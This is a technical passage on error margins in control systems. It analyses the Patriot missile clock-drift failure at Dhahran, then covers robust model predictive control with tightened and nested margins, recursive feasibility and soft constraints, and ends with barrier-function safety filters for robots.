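The controllers in the previous examples measure the state before each step, which stops old errors from building up. The radar of the Patriot air defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia also kept taking new measurements of the target. But the battery's computer worked out where to look next using a time value that became less accurate with every hour of operation, and nothing in the system checked that value.

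On the evening of 25 February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, Iraq fired a Scud ballistic missile at Dhahran. Alpha Battery, the Patriot battery protecting the air base, did not engage it. The missile hit a US Army barracks, killing 28 soldiers and injuring about 100. A congressional subcommittee asked the General Accounting Office (GAO) to investigate whether software had caused the failure. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) concludes that it had. A tiny error in converting clock time had grown for more than 100 hours, until the radar looked for the missile in the wrong place.

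### How the battery decided where to look

The Patriot's radar first searches its whole beam. When it detects something that looks like a Scud, the computer predicts where the object should appear next, using its velocity and the time of the last detection. In its simplest form, the prediction is

next position = last position + velocity × elapsed time

The system then processes only the echoes from a limited area around this position, called the *range gate*. If the object appears there, the system classifies it as a Scud and keeps tracking it with the same calculation. If the gate is empty, the system treats the first detection as a false alarm (Saǧlam, 2016, *Deadly Round-Off Error*).

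The margin for error in the prediction is half the width of the gate. According to the Army's Patriot Project Office, the system loses a Scud only when the gate has shifted by that much or more, so that the target is no longer inside it.

### A tenth of a second in 24 bits

The battery's clock counted tenths of a second from the moment the crew switched the system on. It stored the count as a whole number, without rounding. The error arose when the computer multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits (0.000110011001100…), as one third does in decimal, but the computer's registers held only 24 bits, so they could hold only an approximation of 0.1.

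Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, an article of July 1992 in SIAM News, inferred from the published time errors that the computer kept the first 23 binary digits after the point and dropped the rest. The number it stored was

0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰) ≈ 0.0999999046

The difference from 0.1 is about 0.000000095, as Arnold (2000), in *The Patriot Missile Failure*, also calculates. So each tick of the clock made the calculated time fall behind by another 0.000000095 seconds. An hour has 36,000 ticks, which adds up to 0.0034 seconds, and 100 hours have 3.6 million ticks:

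3,600,000 × 0.000000095367 s ≈ 0.3433 s

GAO lists what this does to the range gate. The percentages in the last column scale up a shift of 20% after eight hours, which the Israeli military had found in its own Patriot data:

| Hours of operation | Error in calculated time (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) | Shift as a share of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
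| 20 (tracking expected to fail) | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 | 180% |
| 100 (Alpha Battery on 25 February) | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

The distances imply a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second, although GAO's text gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour, or about 1,676 metres per second. At the lower speed, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres. The 20-hour limit follows from the Israeli percentage, so it is the same at either speed.

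The error after k ticks is k·ε, with ε = 0.000000095 seconds, which is what the error recursion gives when L = 1. The real error equalled the worst-case bound at every tick because dropping digits always errs in the same direction. After 100 hours, errors with independent random signs would typically have added up to about 0.0002 seconds, in which a Scud travels less than half a metre.

Rounding the stored number to the nearest available value, instead of truncating it, would have reduced ε to a quarter of its size. The battery would then have lost track after about 80 hours instead of 20, which would still have been too early. A wider gate would also only have postponed the failure. To keep a Scud inside it after 100 hours, the gate would have had to be five times as wide, which would have let in more of the irrelevant echoes it was meant to filter out.

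### Why the error did not cancel

Skeel points out that this explanation is odd, because to predict a missile's next position the computer needs the time between two radar pulses, not the time since it was switched on. If the clock times of both pulses are too small by the same 0.0001%, so is the difference between them. For pulses one second apart, the elapsed time would be wrong by about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud moves about two millimetres. This error would be harmless whether the computer had been running for one hour or a hundred.

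Skeel made inquiries and learned that the two times did not go through the same conversion. Programmers had written the original software about 20 years earlier, for slower targets. When the Army had it adapted to ballistic missiles, one of the changes added a more accurate routine for converting clock time. The program needed this routine in about half a dozen places, but the programmers did not insert it in all of them. The computer therefore sometimes subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one. If t₁ and t₂ are the true times of the two pulses, the result was

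t₂ − t₁ × (1 − 2⁻²⁰) = (t₂ − t₁) + 2⁻²⁰ × t₁

The last term is the total error accumulated since the system started. After 100 hours it is 0.3433 seconds, no matter how short the interval between pulses is. The calculated interval was too long, so the computer placed the gate too far along the missile's path.

So the failure could happen only because the improved conversion was used in some places and not others. The errors would have cancelled if the software had used the old conversion throughout, and there would have been almost none if it had used the new one throughout. GAO's report doesn't mention that the two were mixed and attributes the failure to the conversion's limited precision. Skeel doesn't say who told him about the mixture, but his account fits the evidence better, since a uniform conversion error could not have produced a shift that grows with running time.

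The design also made the mistake possible. In *Causal Analysis of the 1991 Patriot Missile System Failure*, Ladkin (2015) considers a question from the software engineer Martyn Thomas, who asked why the calculation used the time since start-up. A time counted from the current radar scan, for example, would have stayed small, and the same crude conversion would have done no harm. (Ladkin assumes that the battery fired and missed, whereas GAO found that it never engaged, but his point about the clock holds either way.) The computer could also have subtracted the two tick counts before converting the difference. Whole numbers subtract exactly, so the accumulated error would never have entered the prediction.

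### Checks against a drifting reference

Each range-gate check resembles a certificate based on a measured state, because the radar observes the real missile and the check passes if the missile is within the margin of its predicted position. But measuring the missile didn't correct the error that had accumulated in the clock reading. The system would have needed a second, accurate clock to detect that error.

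The checks passed as long as the shift was below 50%, because they tested only whether the target was somewhere in the gate, not how close it was to the edge. After eight hours, the clock error had used up two fifths of the margin, and every check could still pass.

Once the shift exceeded 50%, the checks failed without triggering an alarm or a shutdown, because the Patriot treated an empty gate as the absence of a missile. According to Saǧlam, the operators at Dhahran were expecting the Scud because a unit farther forward had tracked it, but they saw no sign of it on their displays. The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991) reports from Army documents that their battalion commander, watching a monitor in a bunker, could see that Alpha Battery's radar was not tracking it.

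By GAO's figures, the battery had by then spent about 80 hours unable to track a Scud. Iraq had fired two Scuds toward Dhahran during this time, early on 23 February. The US Department of Defense's *Iraq's Use of Scuds During Operation Desert Storm* records that the Patriots did not engage the first because it threatened nothing, and that the second broke up in flight. Neither would have alerted anyone to the clock error. Periodic certificates for AI systems could likewise miss drift that nobody measures.

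A target's position within the gate reveals the drift if someone records it. If Scuds always appear off-centre in the same direction, and further off the longer the system has been running, the cause is probably in the system. The Israelis found the 20% shift by connecting data recorders to their Patriots. The Patriot had no built-in recorder, and American commanders decided against using portable ones because they feared the recorders might cause a shutdown.

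### A limit that nobody calculated

The Israeli data reached the Patriot Project Office on 11 February, two weeks before the attack. The shift grows in proportion to running time, so a 20% shift after 8 hours becomes 50% after 20 hours. According to GAO, Army officials did not use the data to work out how long a battery could safely run. They thought the Israeli case was unusual and assumed that other crews did not run their systems for 8 hours or more at a time.

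This assumption came from the Patriot's original purpose. Its designers intended it for use in Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour, and expected it to move every few hours. After four hours, the clock error is about 0.014 seconds, and an aircraft at that top speed flies about 9 metres in that time. In Saudi Arabia, the targets were two and a half times as fast, and the batteries stayed in place to guard airfields and ports.

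The Project Office released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February it warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but didn't say how long. In August 1991, before GAO published its report, The Seattle Times said that operators had received no alert. The new software arrived in Saudi Arabia on 24 February and in Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

A certificate for a system with L = 1 is valid only for a limited number of steps, so it has to state that number. *Drift of a clock using floating-point numbers*, a computer-checked proof by the French research team Toccata, does this for a similar clock. Its error bound depends on how many times the clock has ticked, and the proof covers at most a million ticks of a tenth of a second, or almost 28 hours. The team chose this limit because the clock in its example isn't supposed to run for more than about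 a day. A similar proof for Alpha Battery would have been correct, but it would have stopped covering the clock three days before the attack.

### Restarting the system

Rebooting the Patriot took 60 to 90 seconds and reset its clock to zero. This removed all the accumulated error, because the error was proportional to the clock's count. The reset did not harm the prediction, which depended only on the time between radar pulses.

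Regular restarts keep the error bounded. A crew that restarted its battery every eight hours would never have had a shift of more than 20%, and the battery would have been out of action about 0.3% of the time. Saǧlam suggests a forced restart after 15 hours, with a warning two hours before, or a shorter interval if tests show that smaller shifts impair tracking. The batteries around an airfield could restart in turn, so that only one is off at a time. He notes that a restart does not fix the cause, and the error begins to grow again at the same rate.

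In 2020, the US Federal Aviation Administration also required airlines to switch the electrical power of Boeing 787s off and on at regular intervals. *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) explains that after 51 days of continuous power, the aircraft may lose the function that detects outdated data. Another 787 fault could cut off all alternating current after 248 days. For that fault, the agency first required repeated shutdowns and then, in a 2018 directive, new software. These faults may not involve a gradual drift like the Patriot's, but both directives specify a number of days, which the warning to the Patriot crews did not.

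A restart only helps if the error is in the computer. If a controller's estimate of the water level in a tank has become inaccurate, restarting the controller doesn't correct the estimate, and someone has to measure the level.

### A software fault, not an uncertain world

The clock error was the same at every tick. Anyone who knew how the computer stored 0.1 could calculate the error precisely, and a programmer could remove it entirely. The case therefore doesn't show how to bound an error of unknown size, or what to do when the world behaves differently from the model.

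The Patriots faced that kind of error too. Iraq had lengthened its Scuds to increase their range, and the modified missiles often broke up at altitudes of 15 to 20 kilometres. Even a perfect clock would not have enabled the computer to predict how the pieces would fall. The Scud that hit the barracks also broke up on its way down, and military spokesmen at first blamed this for the battery's failure to engage.

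Without recordings from Alpha Battery, nobody can completely rule that out. GAO examined the program and confirmed the fault, and by its figures, the battery would lose a Scud after 100 hours. The Army's investigators called the software the most likely explanation but said the exact reason would never be known. It is also uncertain whether a battery with a correct clock would have saved the soldiers. According to Saǧlam, GAO later found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9% of the Patriot engagements in the war.

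## Predictive controllers: how the margin grows along a plan

An action that is harmless now can leave a system without any safe action a few steps later, so many controllers plan ahead. The standard method is *model predictive control*. At every step, the controller measures the state and uses the world model to plan its actions for the next N steps. The plan minimizes an objective function while keeping the predicted states within the limits. The controller applies only the first action, then repeats the process. *Once upon a time step* (Parsi, Bartos and colleagues, 2023) lists oil refineries, autonomous vehicles, robots and supply chains among the applications.

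Each plan certifies safety over a horizon of N steps. Every plan starts from a new measurement, so errors don't accumulate from one plan to the next as they did in the Patriot's clock. But within a plan, each prediction builds on the previous one, so the margin has to grow along the plan. If it grows too fast, no plan can satisfy it.

### Margins for a plan without corrections

One unstable system is enough to show how this works:

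x⁺ = 1.2x + u + d, with |x| ≤ 1, |u| ≤ 0.25 and |d| ≤ 0.01

Here u is the controller's action and d is the model error. Suppose the controller calculates the planned states z(0), z(1), z(2) and so on, starting from the measured state, and then carries out the planned actions without measuring again. The distance between the real and the planned state then follows the error recursion with L = 1.2 and ε = 0.01, so the margin at planned step j must be

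m(j) = ε·(Lʲ − 1)/(L − 1) = 0.05 × (1.2ʲ − 1)

| Planned step | Margin without corrections | Margin with corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.074 | 0.034 |
| 10 | 0.260 | 0.045 |
| 16 | 0.874 | 0.049 |
| 17 | 1.059 (no states left) | 0.049 |
| 30 | 11.8 (no states left) | 0.050 |

At step 16, the margin restricts planned states to between −0.13 and 0.13. At step 17 it exceeds 1, so the tightened set is empty. A controller with these margins can't plan 17 steps ahead from any state, including zero.

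Limon, Alamo and Camacho proposed margins of this type in 2002. These margins are easy to use because they require only L and ε. But Köhler, Soloperto and colleagues point out in *A computationally efficient robust model predictive control framework for uncertain nonlinear systems* (2019) that the margins become very conservative for long horizons. The growing errors of learned models similarly limit the horizon.

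These margins allow for a deviation that goes uncorrected until step 17. That will never happen, because the controller measures the state after every step and will respond long before then.

### Planning with the corrections

The planner can take that response into account. Let v(j) be the planned action for step j, and suppose that the controller would actually apply

u = v(j) − 0.4 × (x − z(j))

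If the real state is 0.05 above the plan, the controller pushes it down by an extra 0.02. The deviation e from the plan now follows e⁺ = 1.2e − 0.4e + d = 0.8e + d, and the margin becomes

m(j) = 0.05 × (1 − 0.8ʲ)

The margin never exceeds 0.05, however long the plan is, because the plan now accounts for how the controller will respond to errors. The system's instability and the model's error are unchanged.

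Correcting a deviation of 0.05 takes an action of 0.02, which leaves only 0.23 of the available 0.25 for the planned actions. In general, the planned action at step j needs a margin of 0.4·m(j). If the model error were 0.125, the correction could need the full 0.25 and leave nothing for the plan, so the critical disturbance factor of this correction rule is 12.5.

One might expect a gentler correction to leave more authority for the plan, but in this unstable system it leaves less:

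| Strength of the correction | Deviation remaining after one step | Largest state margin | Largest action margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 95% | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 90% | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 0.4 | 80% | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.7 | 50% | 0.02 | 0.014 |
| 1.2 | 0% | 0.01 | 0.012 |

In an unstable system, weak corrections leave errors that the system keeps amplifying, so the controller eventually needs larger actions. In a stable system, stronger corrections shrink the state margin but require a larger action margin. With L = 0.9, a plan without corrections needs a state margin of 0.1 and no action margin. If the controller cancels each error in one step, the state margin falls to 0.01, but the action margin rises to 0.009.

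Chisci, Rossiter and Zappa (2001), in *Systems with persistent disturbances*, tightened the limits in this way for linear systems. Their margins grow along the plan, as in the last column of the first table. Mayne, Seron and Raković (2005) instead used a robust invariant set of the deviation, which in the example is the interval from −0.05 to 0.05, and applied the full margin of 0.05 to the whole plan. The real states must lie within sets around the planned states, and engineers call these sets a *tube*. Parsi, Anagnostaras and colleagues (2022), in *Computationally efficient robust MPC using optimized constraint tightening*, cited a comparison in which the growing margins performed slightly better.

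### Why there is always a next plan

A predictive controller needs a new plan at every step. *Recursive feasibility* means that if a certified plan exists now and the model error stays within its bound, a certified plan will also exist at the next step. *Once upon a time step* proves that, with this property, the real system never violates the limits if a first plan exists and every plan keeps its first state and first action within them. This is enough because the system carries out only the first action of each plan.

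The difficulty is what happens after the plan ends. A car travelling at 30 metres per second that can brake at 6 metres per second squared needs 75 metres to stop. If its controller plans only one second ahead, it still finds a collision-free plan 60 metres from a wall, even though a collision is already unavoidable.

Planners therefore usually require the last planned state to lie in a *terminal set*, where a simple fixed rule keeps the system within the limits forever. For the car, this could be the states in which it is standing still. *Analysis and design of model predictive control frameworks for dynamic operation* (Köhler, Müller and Allgöwer, 2023) explains why this works if the model is perfect. At the next step, the controller can drop the first action of the old plan, keep the others and add one action from the fixed rule. The terminal set is invariant under that rule, so the new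 plan also ends inside it.

With model error, the measured state no longer lies exactly on the old plan, and the controller has to adjust the remaining actions. In the example, let the terminal set be the interval from −0.575 to 0.575, with the fixed rule u = −0.4x. Suppose that the controller has a certified plan, carries out its first action and then measures x = z(1) + d, where |d| ≤ 0.01. It can construct the next plan from the old one, using the same correction as before:

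new z(j) = old z(j+1) + 0.8ʲ·d

new v(j) = old v(j+1) − 0.4 × 0.8ʲ·d

These states and actions obey the model, because 1.2 × 0.8ʲ·d − 0.4 × 0.8ʲ·d = 0.8ʲ⁺¹·d.

The new plan must also respect the margins. What was step j + 1 of the old plan is now step j. The old planned state stayed at least m(j+1) away from the limits, and the adjustment has moved it by at most 0.01 × 0.8ʲ. At step j, the new plan needs only the margin m(j), and

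m(j+1) = m(j) + 0.01 × 0.8ʲ

So the required margin shrinks by exactly the largest possible adjustment. The same calculation, multiplied by 0.4, covers the actions. Such margins are *nested*, meaning that each exceeds the previous one by at least the effect that a single new error can still have at that step.

The new plan still needs a last action. The old plan ended within 0.575 of zero, and the adjustment adds at most 0.01 × 0.8ᴺ⁻¹. From there, the fixed rule u = −0.4x gives an action of size at most 0.23 + 0.004 × 0.8ᴺ⁻¹, which satisfies the tightened action limit for every N. The next state is at most 0.8 × 0.585 = 0.468 from zero, so the new plan also ends inside the terminal set. The controller needn't use this plan and will usually find a better one, but its existence proves that the search will find a plan. The same argument applies at every later step.

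A flat margin of 0.01 can leave the controller without a plan, even though it measures the state after every step. Suppose that the available action is only 0.205 and the state is 0.99. The controller can plan to stay at 0.99 forever, because this takes an action of 0.198. If an error of 0.01 then moves the state to 1.00, the lowest state the controller can plan for the next step is 1.2 − 0.205 = 0.995, which is above the 0.99 that the flat margin allows. Nested margins reserve 0.02 of the action for corrections, and with the remaining 0.185 the controller can hold a planned state of at most 0.925. Adding the largest deviation of 0.05 gives 0.975, which is exactly the half-width of the largest interval that any controller could keep safe here.

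With nested margins, a longer horizon lets the controller find a plan from more states. If the action limit is 0.25 and the plan has one step, a plan exists only from states within 0.6875 of zero, because that step must reach the terminal set. With six steps, a plan exists from every state within the state limits. Without corrections, the horizon can be only so long, because the margin grows faster than the distance the extra steps make up.

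Choosing the fixed rule also involves a trade-off between a large set of usable starting states and a small region in which the state finally stays. The rule u = −0.4x stays within the action limit up to 0.625 from zero, and the state ends up within 0.05 of zero despite errors. With u = −1.2x, these distances fall to about 0.21 and to 0.01. Chisci, Falugi and Zappa (2002) examine this trade-off in *Receding-horizon control of constrained uncertain linear systems with disturbances*.

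### A quadrotor in ten variables

The example is linear, so one correction works equally well everywhere. Köhler and colleagues extend the argument to nonlinear systems. They assume that some feedback can bring the real trajectory closer to any permitted plan, and that it reduces a suitably defined distance by a factor ρ below 1 at each step. The size s of the tube then follows

s⁺ = ρ·s + w

where w bounds the new model error. The planner has to know how strongly a tube of size s affects each limit, but it doesn't have to calculate the feedback or the distance function, which can be very complicated. The bound w may depend on the planned state and action. The controller can then avoid regions where the model is poor, even if they are far from any limit. Köhler and colleagues prove recursive feasibility with the shifted plan, as above, and they also prove practical stability.

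Simulations test the method on a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, whose state has ten variables. It must climb from a height of 2 to a height of 10 and move 3 units along each horizontal axis, while keeping one horizontal coordinate below 4 and its tilt below 45°. Disturbances add at most 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 to its speeds in the three directions. Each plan covers 3 seconds in ten steps.

The distance is scaled so that every state within 1 of the target respects the limits. At each step, the feedback reduces a deviation to 94.4% of its previous size, and the disturbance adds about 0.048 (the paper prints 0.48, but its formula gives 0.048). After ten steps, the tube has grown to 0.37, leaving a terminal set of radius 0.63. Over an endless plan, the tube would approach 0.86. With the same feedback and distance function, the formulas would therefore allow disturbances up to about 17% larger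 than assumed.

When the margins are calculated from the amplification factor alone, which is 1.8 per step, the tube outgrows the limits at horizons of three steps or more. Planning ten steps ahead would be possible only if the disturbances were 99% smaller. Most of the conservatism in the older method thus comes from ignoring the feedback, not from the size of the model error.

In another simulation, the drone has no such disturbances, but two coefficients of its tilt dynamics may be wrong by 10% and may change over time, so the error is larger when the drone tilts more. The controller needs a longer horizon of 15 steps and keeps peak tilts and commands 30–70% smaller than before. If the controller used one constant error bound for the whole permitted range, either that range or the uncertainty about the coefficients would have to shrink by 85%.

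Calculating the error bound along each plan makes planning take about 4.5 times as long as it does without margins. Using constant disturbance bounds adds no computing time, because the margins are known in advance. In an earlier study of the same drone, a more precise method that recalculates the shape of the tube for every plan took about 500 times as long as planning without margins.

The quadrotor simulations check the limits only every 0.3 seconds, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover the time in between. In the test with uncertain coefficients, the tube calculation treats the state and action as constant during each interval, which the paper acknowledges is an approximation. The controller also needs an exact measurement of all ten variables, which a real drone wouldn't have.

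### Controllers without margins

Even a tiny model error can make margins necessary. Chisci and Zappa (1999) warn in *Robustifying a predictive controller against persistent disturbances* that limits and disturbances together can leave a predictive controller without a plan and make it unstable. This can happen because the optimal plan often runs right along a limit, where the slightest error can push the state over it.

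A controller can also fail while it can still find a plan. Two papers by Grimm, Messina and colleagues, *Examples of zero robustness in constrained model predictive control* (2003) and the journal article *Examples when nonlinear model predictive control is nonrobust* (2004), present controllers that reach their target if the model is perfect but may not under arbitrarily small disturbances. This can happen when there are limits on the state or when a short plan must end in a prescribed place. In these examples, the state can stay well inside the region where plans exist, so the search for a plan never fails and gives no warning.

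A system with two quantities, a and b, shows how a short plan can cause this. The action u can be anything from 0 to 1, and

a⁺ = (1 − u)·a and b⁺ = u·(|a| + |b|)

The action u = 0 sets b to zero and leaves a unchanged, while u = 1 sets a to zero and adds |a| to b. The controller plans two steps ahead, choosing the plan that ends at a = b = 0 with the smallest sum of |a| + |b| along the way. From a = 0 and b = 1, it chooses u = 0 and reaches the target in one step.

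Now suppose a small error changes a to 0.001. The only two-step plan that ends at zero is u = 1 followed by u = 0. The controller applies u = 1, which brings a to 0 and b to 1.001. If another error of 0.001 disturbs a after every step, the controller has to apply u = 1 each time and never reaches the second step of its plan, which would remove b. After 1,000 steps, b has doubled. A smaller error would only make b grow more slowly.

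The cause is a jump in the cost of the best plan. From a = 0 and b = 1, the cost is 1, but it is just over 2 if a differs from zero at all. With three planned steps, the controller would remove b, move the small a into b, and then remove that too, and both quantities would stay within a few thousandths of zero.

If the cost of the best plan changes continuously with the state, small errors do only limited harm as long as the state stays away from the edge of the region where plans exist. This continuity holds for linear models with quadratic costs and linear constraints. It is less certain for nonlinear systems, because the control rule that results from planning is frequently discontinuous, according to Teel's *Discrete Time Receding Horizon Optimal Control*. Even with a discontinuous rule, the system can withstand small errors if the controller brings every state, in a single step, into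 an invariant set that contains no discontinuities.

Allan, Bates and colleagues study when controllers are robust to error without being designed for it, even if the computer stops before finding the best plan (*On the inherent robustness of optimal and suboptimal MPC*, 2016). Köhler and colleagues agree that such robustness holds under suitable conditions, but they note that with strict limits on the state, the tolerable error can be arbitrarily small or even zero. Theorems of this kind typically guarantee only that some positive error is tolerable. A safety certificate needs a specific number for the tolerable error, and getting one requires margins.

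### Smaller margins

The strength of the correction determines how much of the permitted range the margins take up. In the one-variable example, a few values are easy to compare, but Parsi, Anagnostaras and colleagues found no systematic way to choose the feedback for larger systems. They therefore let a computer choose the corrections that minimise the overall size of the margins on states and actions. The response to an error can vary with the number of steps since it occurred, rather than following one fixed rule. The optimisation problem is convex, so computers can solve it reliably, and it has to be solved only once, before the controller starts.

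They test the result on two systems, one with a single mass and one with three masses, held by springs and dampers, and count the starting states on a grid from which a plan exists. In both systems, their controller finds plans from more starting states than the scheme of Chisci, Rossiter and Zappa, in about the same computing time. Where both schemes find plans, the control costs differ by at most 0.5%. A method that optimises the corrections anew for every plan takes about ten times as long to compute.

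Minimising the margins doesn't always maximise the number of usable states. For the single mass with a 15-step plan, the optimised controller at first had fewer usable states than the older scheme. With the added requirement that no margin be larger than in the older scheme, the optimised controller again had more. Engineers can detect this problem before they switch the controller on.

*Once upon a time step* questions whether the margins need to cover several errors. Recursive feasibility requires only that a plan will exist after one more error, whatever the later errors are. In the one-variable example with an action limit of 0.25, the flat margin of 0.01 is therefore sufficient. From any state up to 1, the controller can plan a next state of at most 0.99 and hold it there, so the permitted interval passes the one-step test from the small linear systems. The controller could not do this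 with the weaker action limit of 0.205.

Chisci and Zappa had already used an invariance condition of this kind in 1999 and reported a much larger set of usable states than with tightened limits. But their approach requires a robust invariant set in advance, which is hard to compute for larger systems. Parsi and colleagues instead search for margins that make the set of usable states invariant. They compare their controller with a tube-based one on two masses joined by a spring and a damper whose coefficients are uncertain by 4% and 2%. In 25 simulations with random errors, neither controller violated a limit. The new controller's objective value was 11.4% lower on average (lower is better), and it computed each plan in 2.2 milliseconds instead of 53.9. However, its preparation took 45 seconds instead of 0.06, and the search for the margins isn't convex, so it needs a good starting guess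 and may miss the best solution.

### When no plan exists

If the margins are correct and the first plan exists, the controller should always find another plan. If it doesn't, an assumption must be false, most likely the bound on the model error. But a large error may go unnoticed for a long time, because plans still exist while the state is far from the limits. Comparing each measurement with the state the previous plan predicted is therefore a better test. In the example, a difference of more than 0.01 immediately shows that the error has exceeded its bound.

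Sometimes a plan exists, but the computer doesn't find a good one in time. This case is harmless. In the controllers of *Once upon a time step*, any plan that respects the tightened limits, even if it isn't optimal, guarantees that another will exist. The controller can also fall back on the shifted old plan, which it can calculate with a few multiplications.

The old plan may even help after an error larger than ε. If a single error has size w > ε, the corrections reduce the excess to (w − ε) × 0.8ʲ after j more steps. The remaining plan is still safe if, at each step, the state has at least this much room beyond its margin and the action has enough extra room for the corresponding correction.

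Changing the target can also leave the controller without a feasible plan, because the new terminal set may be out of reach within the horizon or the target itself may be physically impossible. The 2023 overview by Köhler and colleagues describes planning toward an artificial target instead. The controller chooses this target as part of the plan and moves it toward the desired one when it can. The system still respects its limits and only takes longer to arrive.

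If none of this helps, the controller can *soften* the limits. Instead of x ≤ 1, it requires x ≤ 1 + s, where s ≥ 0 is the overstep, and adds a penalty on s to the objective it minimizes. If the limits on the state and the terminal condition are both soft, the controller can always find a plan, but it may cross the limits when it doesn't have to. Suppose the objective is (x − 2)², which is lowest beyond the limit, and each unit of overstep adds a penalty of 1. The controller then chooses x = 1.5, although it could have stayed at 1. If the penalty is 2 or more per unit, it stays at 1. With a quadratic penalty such as 100·s², it always crosses the limit slightly, in this case to about 1.01. *Reformulating Nonrobust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* compares penalty weights and horizons in simulations of controllers that fail under small errors.

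Softening gives up the guarantee that the state never leaves its limits, but it may keep a guarantee that the state will return. In the one-variable example, suppose an unusually large error has pushed the state to 1.1 and later errors are again at most 0.01. If the controller pushes back with its full action of 0.25, the worst-case states over the next four steps are 1.08, 1.056, 1.027 and 0.993, so the state is back within the limits after four steps. Full action also brings the state back from any other point below 1.2. Between 1.2 and 1.25, whether the state returns depends on the errors, and beyond 1.25 it moves further away even without further errors.

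Many machines have a separate backup action for such cases, like an emergency stop. The backup needs its own certificate, covering the states in which the planner can fail as well as those in which it normally works. In the example, full opposing action is a valid backup up to 1.2 if the state may briefly exceed the limit of 1. If crossing 1 destroys the machine, the backup has to start earlier, while the state is still in a set from which the backup can keep it within the limits whatever error comes next.

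## Robot safety filters: margins measured while the robot runs

Many robots get their actions from a source that nobody can certify, such as a neural network or a person with a joystick. A *safety filter* sits between this source and the motors. At every step it checks the proposed action, lets it through if it is safe, and otherwise substitutes the nearest safe one. The filters in this section look only one step ahead, so they need a rule that keeps the robot away from states where no safe action is left.

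The rule uses a *barrier function* h, a number that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. The filter permits an action if, according to the model,

h(next) ≥ (1 − c)·h(now)

where the designer chooses c between 0 and 1. If h is not negative now, it won't be negative at the next step either, so the safe set is invariant. For a robot driving toward a wall, h can be the distance to the wall. With c = 0.1, the robot may use up at most a tenth of the remaining distance per step, which is 20 cm at a distance of 2 m and 1 cm at 10 cm. With c = 1, it may drive right up to the wall in one step, and it would then have to stop dead. A robot that needs time to brake can subtract its braking distance from h.

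### A bounded excursion

Suppose the real next state is within ε of the predicted one, and h changes by at most λ per unit of distance (for the distance to a wall, λ = 1). The real h can then be lower than the predicted one by at most λε:

h(next) ≥ (1 − c)·h(now) − λε

Adding λε/c to both sides gives

h(next) + λε/c ≥ (1 − c)·(h(now) + λε/c)

This is the original condition for the shifted function h + λε/c, so a robot that starts with h ≥ −λε/c stays within that bound forever. With c = 0.1, λ = 1 and ε = 0.02, it can get up to 0.2 outside the safe set. That limit is ten times the one-step error, but it doesn't grow with time. The formula is the familiar ε/(1 − L) with 1 − c in place of L, because the filter makes the barrier value contract even if the robot's own dynamics don't.

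A constant bias is enough to cause nearly the full excursion. If h starts at 1, the robot uses its whole allowance at every step, and the error always points toward the wall, then h is just above zero after 17 steps, −0.02 after 18, and approaches −0.2 after that.

The bound holds only if the filter also works outside the safe set, where the robot must move back toward the set. From h = −0.2, for example, the predicted next value must be at least −0.18. If no available action achieves this, the error can carry the robot further out at every step. A larger c reduces how far h can fall below zero, to 0.04 at c = 0.5, but also lets the robot approach the limit faster and requires a stronger recovery.

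*Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (Kolathaya and Ames, 2018) developed this idea for continuous-time systems. Kolathaya and Ames had seen small sensing errors push cars over the edges of narrow lanes, and delays cause flying robots to collide. Engineers usually added a buffer but had no method for calculating how large it had to be. A set is *input-to-state safe* if, for any disturbance up to a certain size, a slightly larger set is invariant, and the enlargement shrinks to zero as the disturbance does. When the barrier condition allows h to decay at a fixed rate, the enlargement is the effect of the disturbance divided by that rate, which corresponds to λε/c.

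Safety under a perfect model does not imply input-to-state safety. In an example by Kolathaya and Ames, a quantity x must not exceed 2, and its rate of change is −x + x²·u, where u is the action. With u = 0, x decays toward zero, so this action is safe. But if a disturbance adds 1 to the action, the rate of change at x = 2 is +2, and x grows to infinity in about 0.7 units of time. The effect of the disturbance grows with x², so no fixed λε bounds it.

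The action u = −x² solves the problem. It adds −x⁴ to the rate of change, and −x⁴ + x²·d is at most d²/4 for every x. The guaranteed limit becomes 2 + d²/4, or 2.25 for a disturbance of d = 1. This limit is cautious, since no disturbance below 4.5 can push x outward from 2.

### Restoring the original safe set

To keep the robot inside the original set, the filter can add the possible loss to its condition:

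h(predicted) ≥ (1 − c)·h(now) + λε

The real h is at most λε lower than predicted, so it still satisfies the original condition, which has no margin. With the same numbers as before, a robot at the edge must plan to reach at least 0.02, and a robot at 0.2 must plan to stay at 0.2 or more. A robot closer than 0.2 must plan to move away from the edge. The margin therefore replaces the excursion outside the safe set with a strip of the same width inside it where the robot is not allowed to stay.

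Sometimes no action meets the condition. A robot that can move only 0.01 per step can't back away from the edge by 0.02. In a narrow passage whose middle is 0.15 from both walls, a robot standing in the middle must plan to reach a point at least 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.155 from the nearest wall, and no such point exists. Yet the robot could return to the middle after every error and never touch a wall. With c = 0.5, the required distance falls to 0.095, and the filter allows this. The filter can therefore fail to find an action even when the model is accurate enough for safe operation.

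### Learning the size of the error

All of this assumes that the engineer knows ε. If she sets the margin for an error of 0.02 and the true error is 0.03, the uncovered 0.01 permits an excursion of 0.1. If she sets it much too high, the robot will not enter passages that it could use safely.

Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2019), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, revised the safety analysis while the robot was running. They computed a safe set for a quadrotor from a simple point-mass model and a range of disturbances estimated from data. The filter overrode the learning controller when the quadrotor reached the edge of this set or when new observations cast doubt on the estimated range. The quadrotor learned a suitable controller by trial and error without crashing, and it retreated safely from a strong disturbance that the experimenters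 introduced in flight.

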